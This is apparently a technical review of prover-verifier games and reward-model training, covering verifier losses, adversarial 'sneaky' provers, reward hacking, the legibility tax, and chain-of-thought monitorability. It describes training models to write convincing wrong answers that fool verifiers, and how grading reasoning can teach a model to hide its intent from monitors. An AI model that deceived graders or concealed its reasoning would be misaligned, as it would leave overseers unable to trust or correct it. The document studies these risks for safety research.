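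Their experiments also show that rewarding convincingness alone can produce a weak attacker. In a test with 128 requests, they counted an attack as successful if the target gave the response an above-average score while a trusted third model rated it far below average. An attacker trained only to maximise the target's score succeeded about 1% of the time, even with three times the training that gave the best ordinary results. The attacker with the two-part reward succeeded every time. Successful attacks included text with no punctuation and text with random words in the middle, which well-regarded reward models scored highly.

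Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 such responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. When they used the resulting reward model to train a language model in the usual way, they could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Language models trained with the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference.

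In these experiments and in those of Kirchner and colleagues, verifiers trained on deliberately bad answers also became harder to exploit by a model trained only to get a high score. Training against that kind of prover did not reliably protect a verifier from sneaky provers. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm rule, but both sets of results support explicitly rewarding the prover for wrong answers.

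## The verifier's loss, training data and size

Training a prover to write convincing wrong answers is useful only if the verifier learns from them. How much the verifier learns depends on its loss, the mix of solutions in its training data, and its size relative to the prover.

### Scoring solutions singly or in pairs

An absolute loss such as cross-entropy judges each solution on its own. A pairwise loss compares a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, and penalises the verifier unless the correct one scores well above the other. Kirchner and colleagues used a pairwise loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Write $V$ for the verifier's score, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the correct and incorrect solutions, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss is

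$$L_v=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(V(z^+)-V(z^-)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z)^2\big].$$

The published formula lacks a minus sign before the logarithm. The text implies one, because minimising the formula as printed would train the verifier to rank wrong solutions above right ones.

Suppose the correct solution scores 1.2 and the incorrect one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the pairwise term is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the term would be 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the term, because it depends only on their difference. If we instead read the original scores as log-odds, the average cross-entropy loss over the two solutions is 0.53. Adding 10 to both scores raises this loss to about 5.1, because the verifier then assigns the incorrect solution a probability close to 1 of being correct.

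The pairwise term depends only on the differences between scores, so the term with $\lambda$ sets their overall level. Of all pairs of scores one point apart, 0.5 and −0.5 have the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty centres the scores for each problem on zero. Some prover rewards work only if the scores are centred this way. For example, CGC gives a fixed reward of −2 for a role-misaligned solution, so if all the scores for a problem drifted down to around −10, the prover would get a higher reward for misaligned solutions than for aligned ones.

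In preliminary runs, Kirchner and colleagues found the two losses interchangeable for the overall dynamics of training, and they chose the pairwise one for engineering convenience. They give no figures, but the mathematics makes the finding plausible. If exactly one of two solutions is correct, and their odds of being correct are $o_1$ and $o_2$, the probability that it is the first is

$$\frac{o_1}{o_1+o_2}=\sigma(\log o_1-\log o_2).$$

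The ideal score under a pairwise loss is the log-odds that a solution is correct, plus an arbitrary constant for each problem. Under cross-entropy, the ideal score is the log-odds alone. Cross-entropy could also reward a verifier for knowing which problems are hard, but that knowledge doesn't help when half the solutions to every problem are correct.

Kim and Lee used cross-entropy in their replication and saw a similar training pattern, but they changed too many other things to isolate the effect of the loss. They also kept a squared penalty on the score. Their formula applies the penalty to a probability, so it pushes every score towards rejection instead of centring it, but with $\lambda=0.005$ the effect is tiny.

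### Ranking well without a usable threshold

A verifier can rank solutions perfectly within each problem even when no single threshold separates correct from incorrect solutions across problems. Suppose it scores the correct and incorrect solutions to one problem 1.2 and 0.2, and those to another −0.5 and −1.5. Any threshold low enough to accept both correct solutions also accepts the incorrect one scored 0.2. Centring would move both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would work. But centring applies only to the training problems, and on a new problem the verifier may score every solution too high or too low by the same amount. This error makes the threshold unreliable without changing the ranking, so balanced best-of-n, which measures only ranking, cannot detect it.

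*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers for coding agents, which are language models that repair software over many steps. Two early verifiers were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. As rewards for reinforcement learning, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The verifier that supported steady improvement had an AUC 0.095 higher, calculated by pooling attempts at all tasks and so comparing scores across problems. Its calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the actual share of successes, was a third of the other's. It gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failed ones, so a single threshold could separate them, while the other verifier's scores for successes and failures overlapped.

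Two verifiers are too few to establish the cause of the collapse, but they do show that best-of-n can hide a large difference in quality. They also show that an absolute loss does not guarantee a usable threshold, since Shum and colleagues use such a loss, training their verifiers to predict yes or no for each attempt. SRC should tolerate errors that raise or lower all of a problem's scores equally better than other rewards do, because it subtracts the problem's average score before rewarding the prover.

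### Does a pairwise loss reduce false positives?

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, hypothesise that a pairwise loss is strictly easier to optimise because the verifier only has to learn relative performance. Absolute scores caused trouble in *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. When the reward depended on how close a written score came to the truth, the model could settle on a safe 0.5, and keeping training stable required a rule that gave no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the correct label.

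The most detailed comparison concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, start from an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct although only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake. They argue that cross-entropy on such data makes a verifier too generous. They then retrained an existing verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, in several ways and tested it on PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled steps:

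| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, from easy pairs to hard ones | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Absolute loss, 132,000 examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, enlarged data, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

On the enlarged data, the pairwise verifier accepted about 20 percentage points fewer wrong steps than the absolute one, though it still accepted nearly half of them. The easy-to-hard ordering may account for some of this reduction, although it made little difference on the small dataset. The pairwise verifier also rejected twice as many correct steps, so part of the change is due to greater strictness. But when Agrawal and colleagues varied the threshold, the pairwise verifier offered a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than the original.

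Agrawal and colleagues consider this trade worthwhile because false positives limit what best-of-n can achieve. Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects, and we pick at random among the solutions it accepts. If a share $p$ of solutions is correct and the verifier accepts every correct solution and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, then with many samples the chance that the pick is correct approaches

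$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If half the solutions are correct and the verifier makes only false positives, at a rate of $\alpha=0.2$, more sampling never raises the chance of returning a correct solution above 83%. If the verifier makes only false negatives, the chance approaches 100%, because some correct solution is eventually accepted. If it makes both errors, false negatives also lower the limit, which is the verifier's precision. At $\alpha=0.2$, a verifier that rejects half the correct solutions has a limit of 71%.

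Agrawal and colleagues also used their verifier as a reward for training a small language model. The model scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original verifier, but it scored slightly lower on two of the five other benchmarks. This experiment tests the verifier under real optimisation pressure. However, the baseline is the original verifier rather than one trained with an absolute loss on the same data, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole recipe than for the pairwise loss.

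### Balancing correct and incorrect solutions

Kirchner and colleagues use equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions so that the verifier can't achieve a low loss just by learning how often the prover is right. If 90% of solutions were correct, a verifier that gave every solution a 0.9 probability of being correct would have a cross-entropy of only 0.33. On balanced data, the lowest cross-entropy it can achieve without reading the solutions is 0.69. Balancing the data also provides more training pairs for a pairwise loss, which compares a correct solution with an incorrect one. Sixteen solutions to a problem yield 64 such pairs if eight are correct, but only 28 if fourteen are.

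Balancing correct and incorrect solutions across a whole round does not remove the shortcut that separation creates. Balancing them within each role would help, because the role that produced a solution would then give no information about whether it is correct. This would require more sampling, since a sneaky prover that is wrong 95% of the time produces only about one correct solution in twenty. Kirchner and colleagues do not report trying to balance within roles.

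Equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions are not necessarily best for every purpose. Shum and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts, and found that 2:1 worked best overall. The ratio mostly affected calibration. On attempts by their stronger agent, the AUC was 0.755 at 2:1 and 0.738 at 1:8, while the calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.541. The base rate probably explains much of that rise, because the agent solved 67% of the tasks but only 11% of the attempts in the 1:8 training data were successful. Developers who train on balanced data should therefore set the acceptance threshold using a sample of solutions in which the share of correct answers matches what they expect in use.

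### Keeping solutions from earlier provers

To keep old deceptions in the verifier's data, Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round the same weight, while Kim and Lee double the weight with each new round. Suppose the equal weighting also covers the untrained prover. The shares in the verifier's data are then:

| Sets of solutions so far | Newest, equal weights | Newest, doubling | Oldest, equal weights | Oldest, doubling |
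|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 57% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 20% | 3% |
| 9 | 11% | 50% | 11% | 0.2% |

If every round's data gets equal weight, the newest deceptions become a small part of the data just when they are hardest to spot. Doubling the weight each round keeps them at half the data or more, but almost removes the oldest solutions, including the untrained prover's solutions, which may help against separation. No one has compared the two schemes in the same game.

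Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a similar comparison for training on human preferences in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a reward model of 70 million parameters learned from the latest language model's responses, and a language model of 410 million parameters then trained against it. A much larger reward model replaced human judges. They compared training the small reward model on only the newest data, on a sample of the same total size drawn from all rounds, and on everything collected so far.

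Keeping all the data worked best, while the fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the newest data alone. By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all of it had four times as much data, so quantity may explain most of its advantage. Kirchner and colleagues' data resembles the fixed-size sample, so they might gain more from letting the dataset grow than from adjusting the weights. However, Wolf and colleagues had no sneaky prover, and their comparison does not test whether old exploits return.

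Shum and colleagues also found that quantity matters. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes chose worse as the number of candidates grew.

### Separate problems and fresh starts

Training the verifier and prover on different problems guards against memorisation. If the prover trained on problems whose answers the verifier had memorised, it could not deceive the verifier, and the verifier would look robust until it was given new problems. The split halves the data for each model, and Kirchner and colleagues added their synthetic problems partly to keep a lack of data from limiting training.

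Kirchner and colleagues return both models to their starting weights each round. Because they also keep the amount of verifier training constant, any change in the verifier between rounds comes from the data. Resetting the prover undoes the damage from exploiting an earlier verifier. A prover that has collapsed into a few odd phrases explores too little to find new solutions.

Wolf and colleagues found that resetting the language model was the most robust choice. Models that continued from the previous round's weights could not recover after exploiting the reward model, and their average score from the large reward model did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the worst runs. Wolf and colleagues always started their reward models afresh, so their results support resetting the prover,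 but they did not test whether resetting the verifier helps.

Resets also have a drawback in a prover-verifier game. The prover has to relearn how to deceive in every round, so the verifier never trains on a deception that takes longer than one round to learn.

Freezing the verifier during each round also makes training more stable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes the instability of adversarial training to the policy having to optimise against a reward model that changes during training. It avoids the problem with rejection sampling, which draws several responses from an initial policy and uses the reward model to select among them. This takes less compute than training an attacker, but it can only find deceptions that the initial policy already produces fairly often.

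### Where the wrong solutions come from

Agrawal and colleagues say that wrong steps borrowed from other problems are too easy to reject, that artificial edits can leave traces the verifier learns to recognise, and that adversarial examples from a model require extra generation and filtering. Their own method is to take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong continuation of an earlier point. In the solution of a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a bad next step if the equation has not yet been simplified. This enlarged their data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels.

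These examples train the verifier to detect skipped reasoning but not false reasoning, since the later step may be true. They suit a pairwise loss, which only requires the actual next step to score higher than the later one. An absolute loss requires labeling the later step as wrong even when it is true.

Agrawal and colleagues' easy-to-hard ordering has a drawback for prover-verifier games. They discard every pair in which the incorrect step scores higher than the correct one, because such pairs are too difficult to learn from reliably. But a successful sneaky prover produces these pairs, and the verifier needs to learn from them. A game could instead introduce them late in training.

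Examples from a trained attacker show the verifier's actual weaknesses, if someone can label them. For open-ended requests, Bukharin and colleagues infer that a response is bad when a second reward model gives it a low score. Agrawal and colleagues object that this line of work makes the strong assumption that unusual responses are incorrect. If some are good, training on them as bad examples would teach the verifier to reject good answers for being unusual.

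The attacker's responses can also be used to train a separate detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" policy to exploit a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An Auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others. This suggests it had learned more than the style of one attacker, which would be the equivalent of separation here.

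### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues measure the verifier's size by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's. They varied this from one ten-thousandth to parity:

| Verifier's relative compute | Training with SRC | Training on convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable, with weak and hard-to-read provers | Smaller gains in robustness |
| 1/1,000 | Works as intended | Smaller gains, partly reversed in later rounds |
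| About 1/300 to 1/100 | Works as intended | Largest gains |
| Parity | No gain in robustness; strong but hard-to-read provers | Smaller gains |

With SRC, the dynamics were much the same from 1/1,000 up to about 1/60. With the smallest verifier, the provers produced nonsense. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define useful notations, gave 3 times 5 as 190, and answered 385 dollars, although the question asked for an age. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that verification may be impossible for a model this limited. If the verifier cannot distinguish coherent solutions from nonsense, its score does not reward the prover for writing coherently.

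One suggestion is that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes when the two models are the same size. A related possibility is that models of the same size and family share blind spots, so the verifier misses the errors the prover naturally makes. Testing a verifier of equal size from another family would help separate these explanations.

Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor settings may explain the results at both extremes, since they tuned the data mixture for SRC at only one verifier size. A verifier as large as the prover might need a different mixture. The evidence from human readers on the parity provers is also weak because it comes from the flawed pilot.

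With convincingness as the only objective, and up to a ratio of 1/100, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. They also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy. The smaller gain at parity does not necessarily mean the verifier is weak, since one that starts out robust has less room to improve.

Other studies cover only a small part of this range. Kim and Lee briefly replaced their verifier of 1.5B parameters with a 0.5B one, against a 7B prover, and saw little improvement in legibility. Wolf and colleagues got consistently better results with a 160M reward model than with a 70M one, against a 410M policy. In these four pairings, the verifier or reward model had between about 1/14 and 2/5 as many parameters as the prover or policy. Kirchner and colleagues tested almost none of this interval in their experiments with SRC.

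## Separating the correct answer from the checkable proof

Training a prover against a verifier changes how the prover writes and how often its answers are correct. To measure both effects, Kirchner and colleagues trained a baseline prover without a verifier, using reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether its final answer was correct.

The baseline prover became very accurate at school maths, but its solutions grew longer and harder to follow. It began to solve each problem several ways within one solution. Late in training the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps its accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length. This reward encourages any extra text that makes the right answer slightly more likely, however much it confuses a reader.

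### The human study

In their main human study, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The study compared solutions from the starting model, from the baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round of training with SRC, the reward that puts convincingness first. For each test problem, the sample included at most one right and one wrong solution from each prover. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Contractors were paid for finishing tasks, whether or not they judged correctly, and got no feedback.

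In one sample task, readers must judge a solution to a problem about the total weight of five animals and their 20-pound container. The frog, the beetle and the toad weigh 50 pounds each, the snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and the bird weighs 20 pounds less. The solution correctly gives the total as 260 pounds, but one line claims that "the pink frog is a green toad". Readers were told to be lenient about language, to concentrate on the mathematics, and not to use a calculator or scratch paper.

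Readers could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with the baseline's solutions, especially on problems the baseline often got wrong, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

With each round, the helpful prover solved more problems, and readers judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than at the start, but its solutions were only as legible as the starting model's. Since legibility rose over the rounds to reach that level, solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than the starting model's. The starting model had learned from human-written derivations, so its legibility was a high standard to match.

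Nobody can finish a long solution in 45 seconds, even if every line is clear, so some of the baseline's poor result may come from length rather than obscurity. The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues dropped about a third of the problems because all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong. An accurate prover loses more of its easy problems this way, so readers may have seen harder problems from the baseline than from the starting model. A breakdown of the results by how often each model solved a problem partly controls for this.

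The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became worse at judging these solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from the flawed pilot, where readers saw the rounds in order. Readers had a minute per solution and judged most sneaky solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. Practice should have made them better, so it cannot explain the decline, but fatigue can. However, GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of solution suggest that the flaws became subtler, which makes a real decline plausible.

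The pilot also included solutions from provers trained on convincingness alone. Readers' accuracy on these did not change significantly over three rounds, although the verifiers in that experiment generally became harder to exploit. If the result is right, a verifier that is harder to exploit does not necessarily lead the prover to write more readable solutions. But practice and fatigue could have hidden a real change.

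### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax, the accuracy a prover loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions and not just correct ones. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the baseline's at about 80%, a tax of about 20 percentage points.

That figure depends on when the baseline's training stops. An earlier version of the baseline would have been less accurate but easier to read, so the tax would have been smaller. The fairest comparison would match the two provers on legibility and then compare their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues considered stopping the baseline early but knew of no principled way to decide when.

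Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that their design made the legibility tax larger than necessary, because the prover's solution has to serve as both its working and its proof. The working may include false starts, repeated calculations and notes that help only the model, all of which a proof should leave out. When the verifier scores the working, the prover may have to give up habits that help it find the answer. They proposed, but did not test, training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into a proof.

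### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built this version, the decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then fix its weights. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for the verifier. Like the prover in the ordinary game, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong, and the sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer.

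Their looser definition of completeness, which leaves out the prover's accuracy, suits this division of labour. A fixed solver that makes mistakes could never meet the stricter definition, however well the translator writes. But developers then have to report accuracy as well, because a translator that is always wrong, paired with a verifier that rejects everything, counts as complete and sound.

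Write $t$ for the faithful translation and $t'$ for the sneaky one. Let $f(t)$ be 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer, and $c(t')$ be 1 if the sneaky translation's answer is correct. The translator's reward in the theory is

$$R=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(t),f(t))\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(t'),1-c(t'))\big],$$

where $r$ meets the same two conditions as in the ordinary game. The only change is that agreement with the solver replaces correctness in the first term. The verifier still learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, whichever translator wrote the text.

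Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading equilibria of this game are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Their proof has to cover the case where the solver is wrong, which the ordinary game rules out at equilibrium. In that case, both translators have to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. A sound verifier gives them both a score of zero, and neither can gain by writing something else.

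### The reversed sign

In practice, Kim and Lee do not reward the faithful translator for fooling the verifier. The translator writes four solutions for each prompt, and $V'$ is a solution's score after they have scaled the batch to mean 0 and variance 1. As in the sneaky role, a below-average score earns a faithful translation −2, and so does changing the solver's answer. Otherwise, its reward is

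$$(2c-1)\,V',$$

where $c$ is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a convincing translation therefore becomes a penalty when the solver has made a mistake.

Suppose four faithful translations all keep the solver's answer and receive verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Verifier's score | $V'$ | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
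| 2 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

If the solver is wrong, the best translation for the reader would be one that the verifier rejects. But the two least convincing translations get the lowest reward, and the highest goes to one that scores just above average. With four solutions in a batch, $V'$ can never exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets more reward than an unconvincing one. In the example, its reward is also slightly above the batch average of −1.45, so training would still reinforce it a little. The reversed sign weakens the incentive to defend the solver's mistakes convincingly, but creating an incentive to expose them would require higher rewards for low scores whenever the solver was wrong.

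The sneaky translator, like the sneaky prover in their replication, sees the true answer so it knows which one to avoid. It also sees the solver's solution, and may defend any mistake in it or invent a new one. This makes it a stronger opponent for the verifier than a sneaky prover that has to solve the problem alone.

### Accuracy without the tax

Kim and Lee used 16,000 school maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators, and tested accuracy on another 1,024:

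| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator was 0.1 points less accurate than the solver, a difference of one problem. It kept the solver's answer on all but two of the test problems (99.8%).

The prompt gives the faithful translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer, so the 99.8% is evidence only that the translator can copy a number. The prompt also instructs it to follow the solver's reasoning, but neither the reward nor the measure of faithfulness checks whether it does.

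Once the translator copies the solver's answer, the system must be about as accurate as the solver. The accuracy lost to legibility could then reappear as correct answers that the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepted only two fifths of the correct translations, the system would deliver accepted, correct answers on about 23% of problems, about the same as the ordinary prover would if the verifier accepted all its correct solutions. Kim and Lee do not report how many correct or incorrect translations their verifier accepts.

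If the verifier's error rates do hold up, the solver's higher accuracy is valuable. A verifier that accepts every correct solution and 10% of incorrect ones would have a precision of 93% when 57% of the solutions are correct, but only 74% at the ordinary prover's rate of 22.3%.

Kim and Lee report little direct evidence about the verifier. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. They ran eight rounds but show how training progressed only for these two, and they did not attack the finished verifier with new translators.

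They did not test legibility with human readers either. They judge from sample outputs that the faithful translations became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples shows why shorter is not always better. The task is to find how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. By the eighth round, the faithful translator also calculates 126 but gives 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and answers 126.

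To tell these two translations apart, the verifier has to detect from the problem that an addition is missing and do it itself. The solver's own solution is easier to check than the faithful translation because it includes that step. The verifier's labels depend only on the final answer, so training does not teach a verifier that can do the addition to score the translation lower for omitting it. The example also raises doubt that this experiment could have shown much gain in legibility. The solver's text was still clear, unlike the late solutions from Kirchner and colleagues' baseline, so the translator had little to repair.

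The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The translator starts with a complete solution from a trained solver, while the ordinary prover has to solve the problem in the text that the verifier reads. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy. A prover that could reason privately before writing its proof would be a better baseline. If it matched the decoupled system, developers could avoid the tax with a private scratchpad instead of a separate translator.

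The ordinary prover also had less chance to learn the math. The solver trained only for correctness for eight passes through its data. The prover split its training between helpful and sneaky roles, and if it followed the original procedure, it restarted every round from the base model, with 9.6% accuracy. The gap of about 35 points between solver and prover therefore can't be used to estimate how much training for legibility reduces accuracy.

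### Pressure on the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes while working out an answer. Developers read it, or have other models read it, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

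In the ordinary prover-verifier game, the chain of thought is the solution, so the verifier's score rewards some ways of writing it over others. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pressure could worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its intent. Suppose a prover guesses an answer and then writes a derivation that leads to it. If the verifier gives lower scores to solutions that mention guessing, the prover can earn more reward by not mentioning the guess. The derivation may be valid and easy to check, but it no longer shows how the model found the answer. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it removes evidence that a monitor would use to identify the model's intentions.

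The sneaky role makes this worry more concrete because it rewards the prover for reasoning that conceals a deliberate error, and the helpful role uses the same weights. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether skill at concealing errors carries over to the helpful role.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for what developers should document before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

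A verifier that scores the prover's whole chain of thought is the kind of automated grader this guideline excludes. The decoupled game is easier to reconcile with the guideline because the solver's reward depends only on its final answer, and the verifier reads only the translation. The solver's weights are fixed by the time the verifier scores the translation, so the scores cannot change how the solver reasons. Training still pushes the translation to be convincing, so a monitor should read the solver's working instead.

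The damage done by a given amount of grading is uncertain. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders in some training runs for its released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This is some reassurance about accidental exposure, but a prover-verifier game applies the pressure deliberately, with the verifier's score as a main part of the reward.

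Reasoning can become uninformative even when graders never see it. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline became unintelligible when the reward depended only on the final answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect indicators of monitorability: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what they write in their chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase that control. OpenAI calls the indicators imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A separate translator protects the solver's reasoning from the verifier's influence, but not from these other effects of training.

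## Verifiers trained to write out their judgement

Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers read a solution and return a single number. A language model can instead write out its check of each step before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Writing lets it redo a calculation, such as the false division in the paint problem, that it might not manage while producing only a score. Its criticisms can also show a reader, or the prover, where the mistake is.

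Developers train these verifiers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each check. Nobody has to write example checks for the verifier to imitate, which would be expensive for long proofs, but it is hard to decide what to reward.

### What a right verdict is worth

The simplest reward depends only on the verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge solutions, and rewards the model as a judge if its verdict matches the known label. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes the same rule for mathematical proofs, where the verifier writes a long check but the reward depends only on one yes-or-no answer.

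Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $r$ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $s$ the share of wrong ones that it rejects. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

$$p\,r+(1-p)\,s.$$

On balanced data, tossing a coin or accepting every solution earns an average reward of 0.5, while a careful verifier that rejects 95% of wrong solutions but also 15% of correct ones earns 0.90. If 90% of solutions are correct, the careful verifier earns only 0.86 and accepting everything earns 0.90, so training favours a verifier that checks nothing.

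Balancing does not ensure that the reasons behind a verdict are sound. Suppose a verifier rejects the misleading paint solution by claiming that the three areas do not add up to 1,150 square feet. They do, and the real mistake is in the division. The verifier still earns the full reward because its verdict is right. It can also earn the full reward for accepting a correct solution when its check only repeats the solution with approving remarks.

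A verifier's false reasons matter even to someone who only wants the verdict. If the verifier rejects a solution without finding the error, it is reacting to something else, perhaps an implausible answer or a clumsy style. A prover can remove that cue without fixing the error.

### Groups that teach nothing

Several of the systems below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. The verifier writes, say, eight checks of one solution. The training signal for check $i$, called its advantage, is

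$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If six verdicts are right and two wrong, the right ones have an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong ones about −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the verifier learns nothing from that solution. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) notes this gap and adds that DAPO, a later variant of the method, filters such groups out. Filtering saves computation but does not recover the missing signal.

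If each verdict is right with probability $q$, a group of eight is useless with probability $q^8+(1-q)^8$, because all eight are right or all are wrong. This probability is under 1% at $q=0.5$ and 43% at $q=0.9$. Losing the easy cases does little harm, but groups are also lost on the most convincing deceptions. If the verifier catches a deception only 2% of the time, 85% of groups are useless, and if it never catches the deception, all of them are.

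A verifier that learns only by comparing its own attempts has to catch an error at least once by chance before it can learn from it. This is a serious weakness in a prover-verifier game, because a successful sneaky prover produces exactly the solutions that the verifier always gets wrong. A verifier trained with cross-entropy gets its largest loss from such solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day's relabelled conversations also provide a training signal on them, because they train the verifier directly on the true verdict.

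### Training both models to help each other

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a written-verdict verifier together. The generator plays the prover's part but tries to be right, so the game is cooperative. It earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier also judges each of the solution's $K$ steps, and an accepted step earns the generator $1/K$ while a rejected one costs it $1/K$. Separate advantages for the answer and the steps go into a weighted sum:

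$$A=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{step}}.$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, which limits how much the generator can gain from a favorable verdict late in training. The verifier is trained without step-level labels. It receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict on the answer is correct, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format.

The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first fine-tuned on solutions written by a 70B model, and the verifier was Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at maths. After 40 warm-up steps for the verifier, training alternated between the two, with three generator updates for each verifier update. The training set had 455,000 problems with known answers.

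Early in training, the generator was mostly wrong, and the verifier quickly collapsed into always answering "incorrect". GRPO makes this collapse hard to escape because it trains on differences in reward between checks of the same solution. When every check gives the same verdict, there are no differences to train on, even if the solution is correct and the verdict is wrong. *RL Tango* prevents the collapse by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, this reduces their combined influence from four times that of the correct ones to twice.

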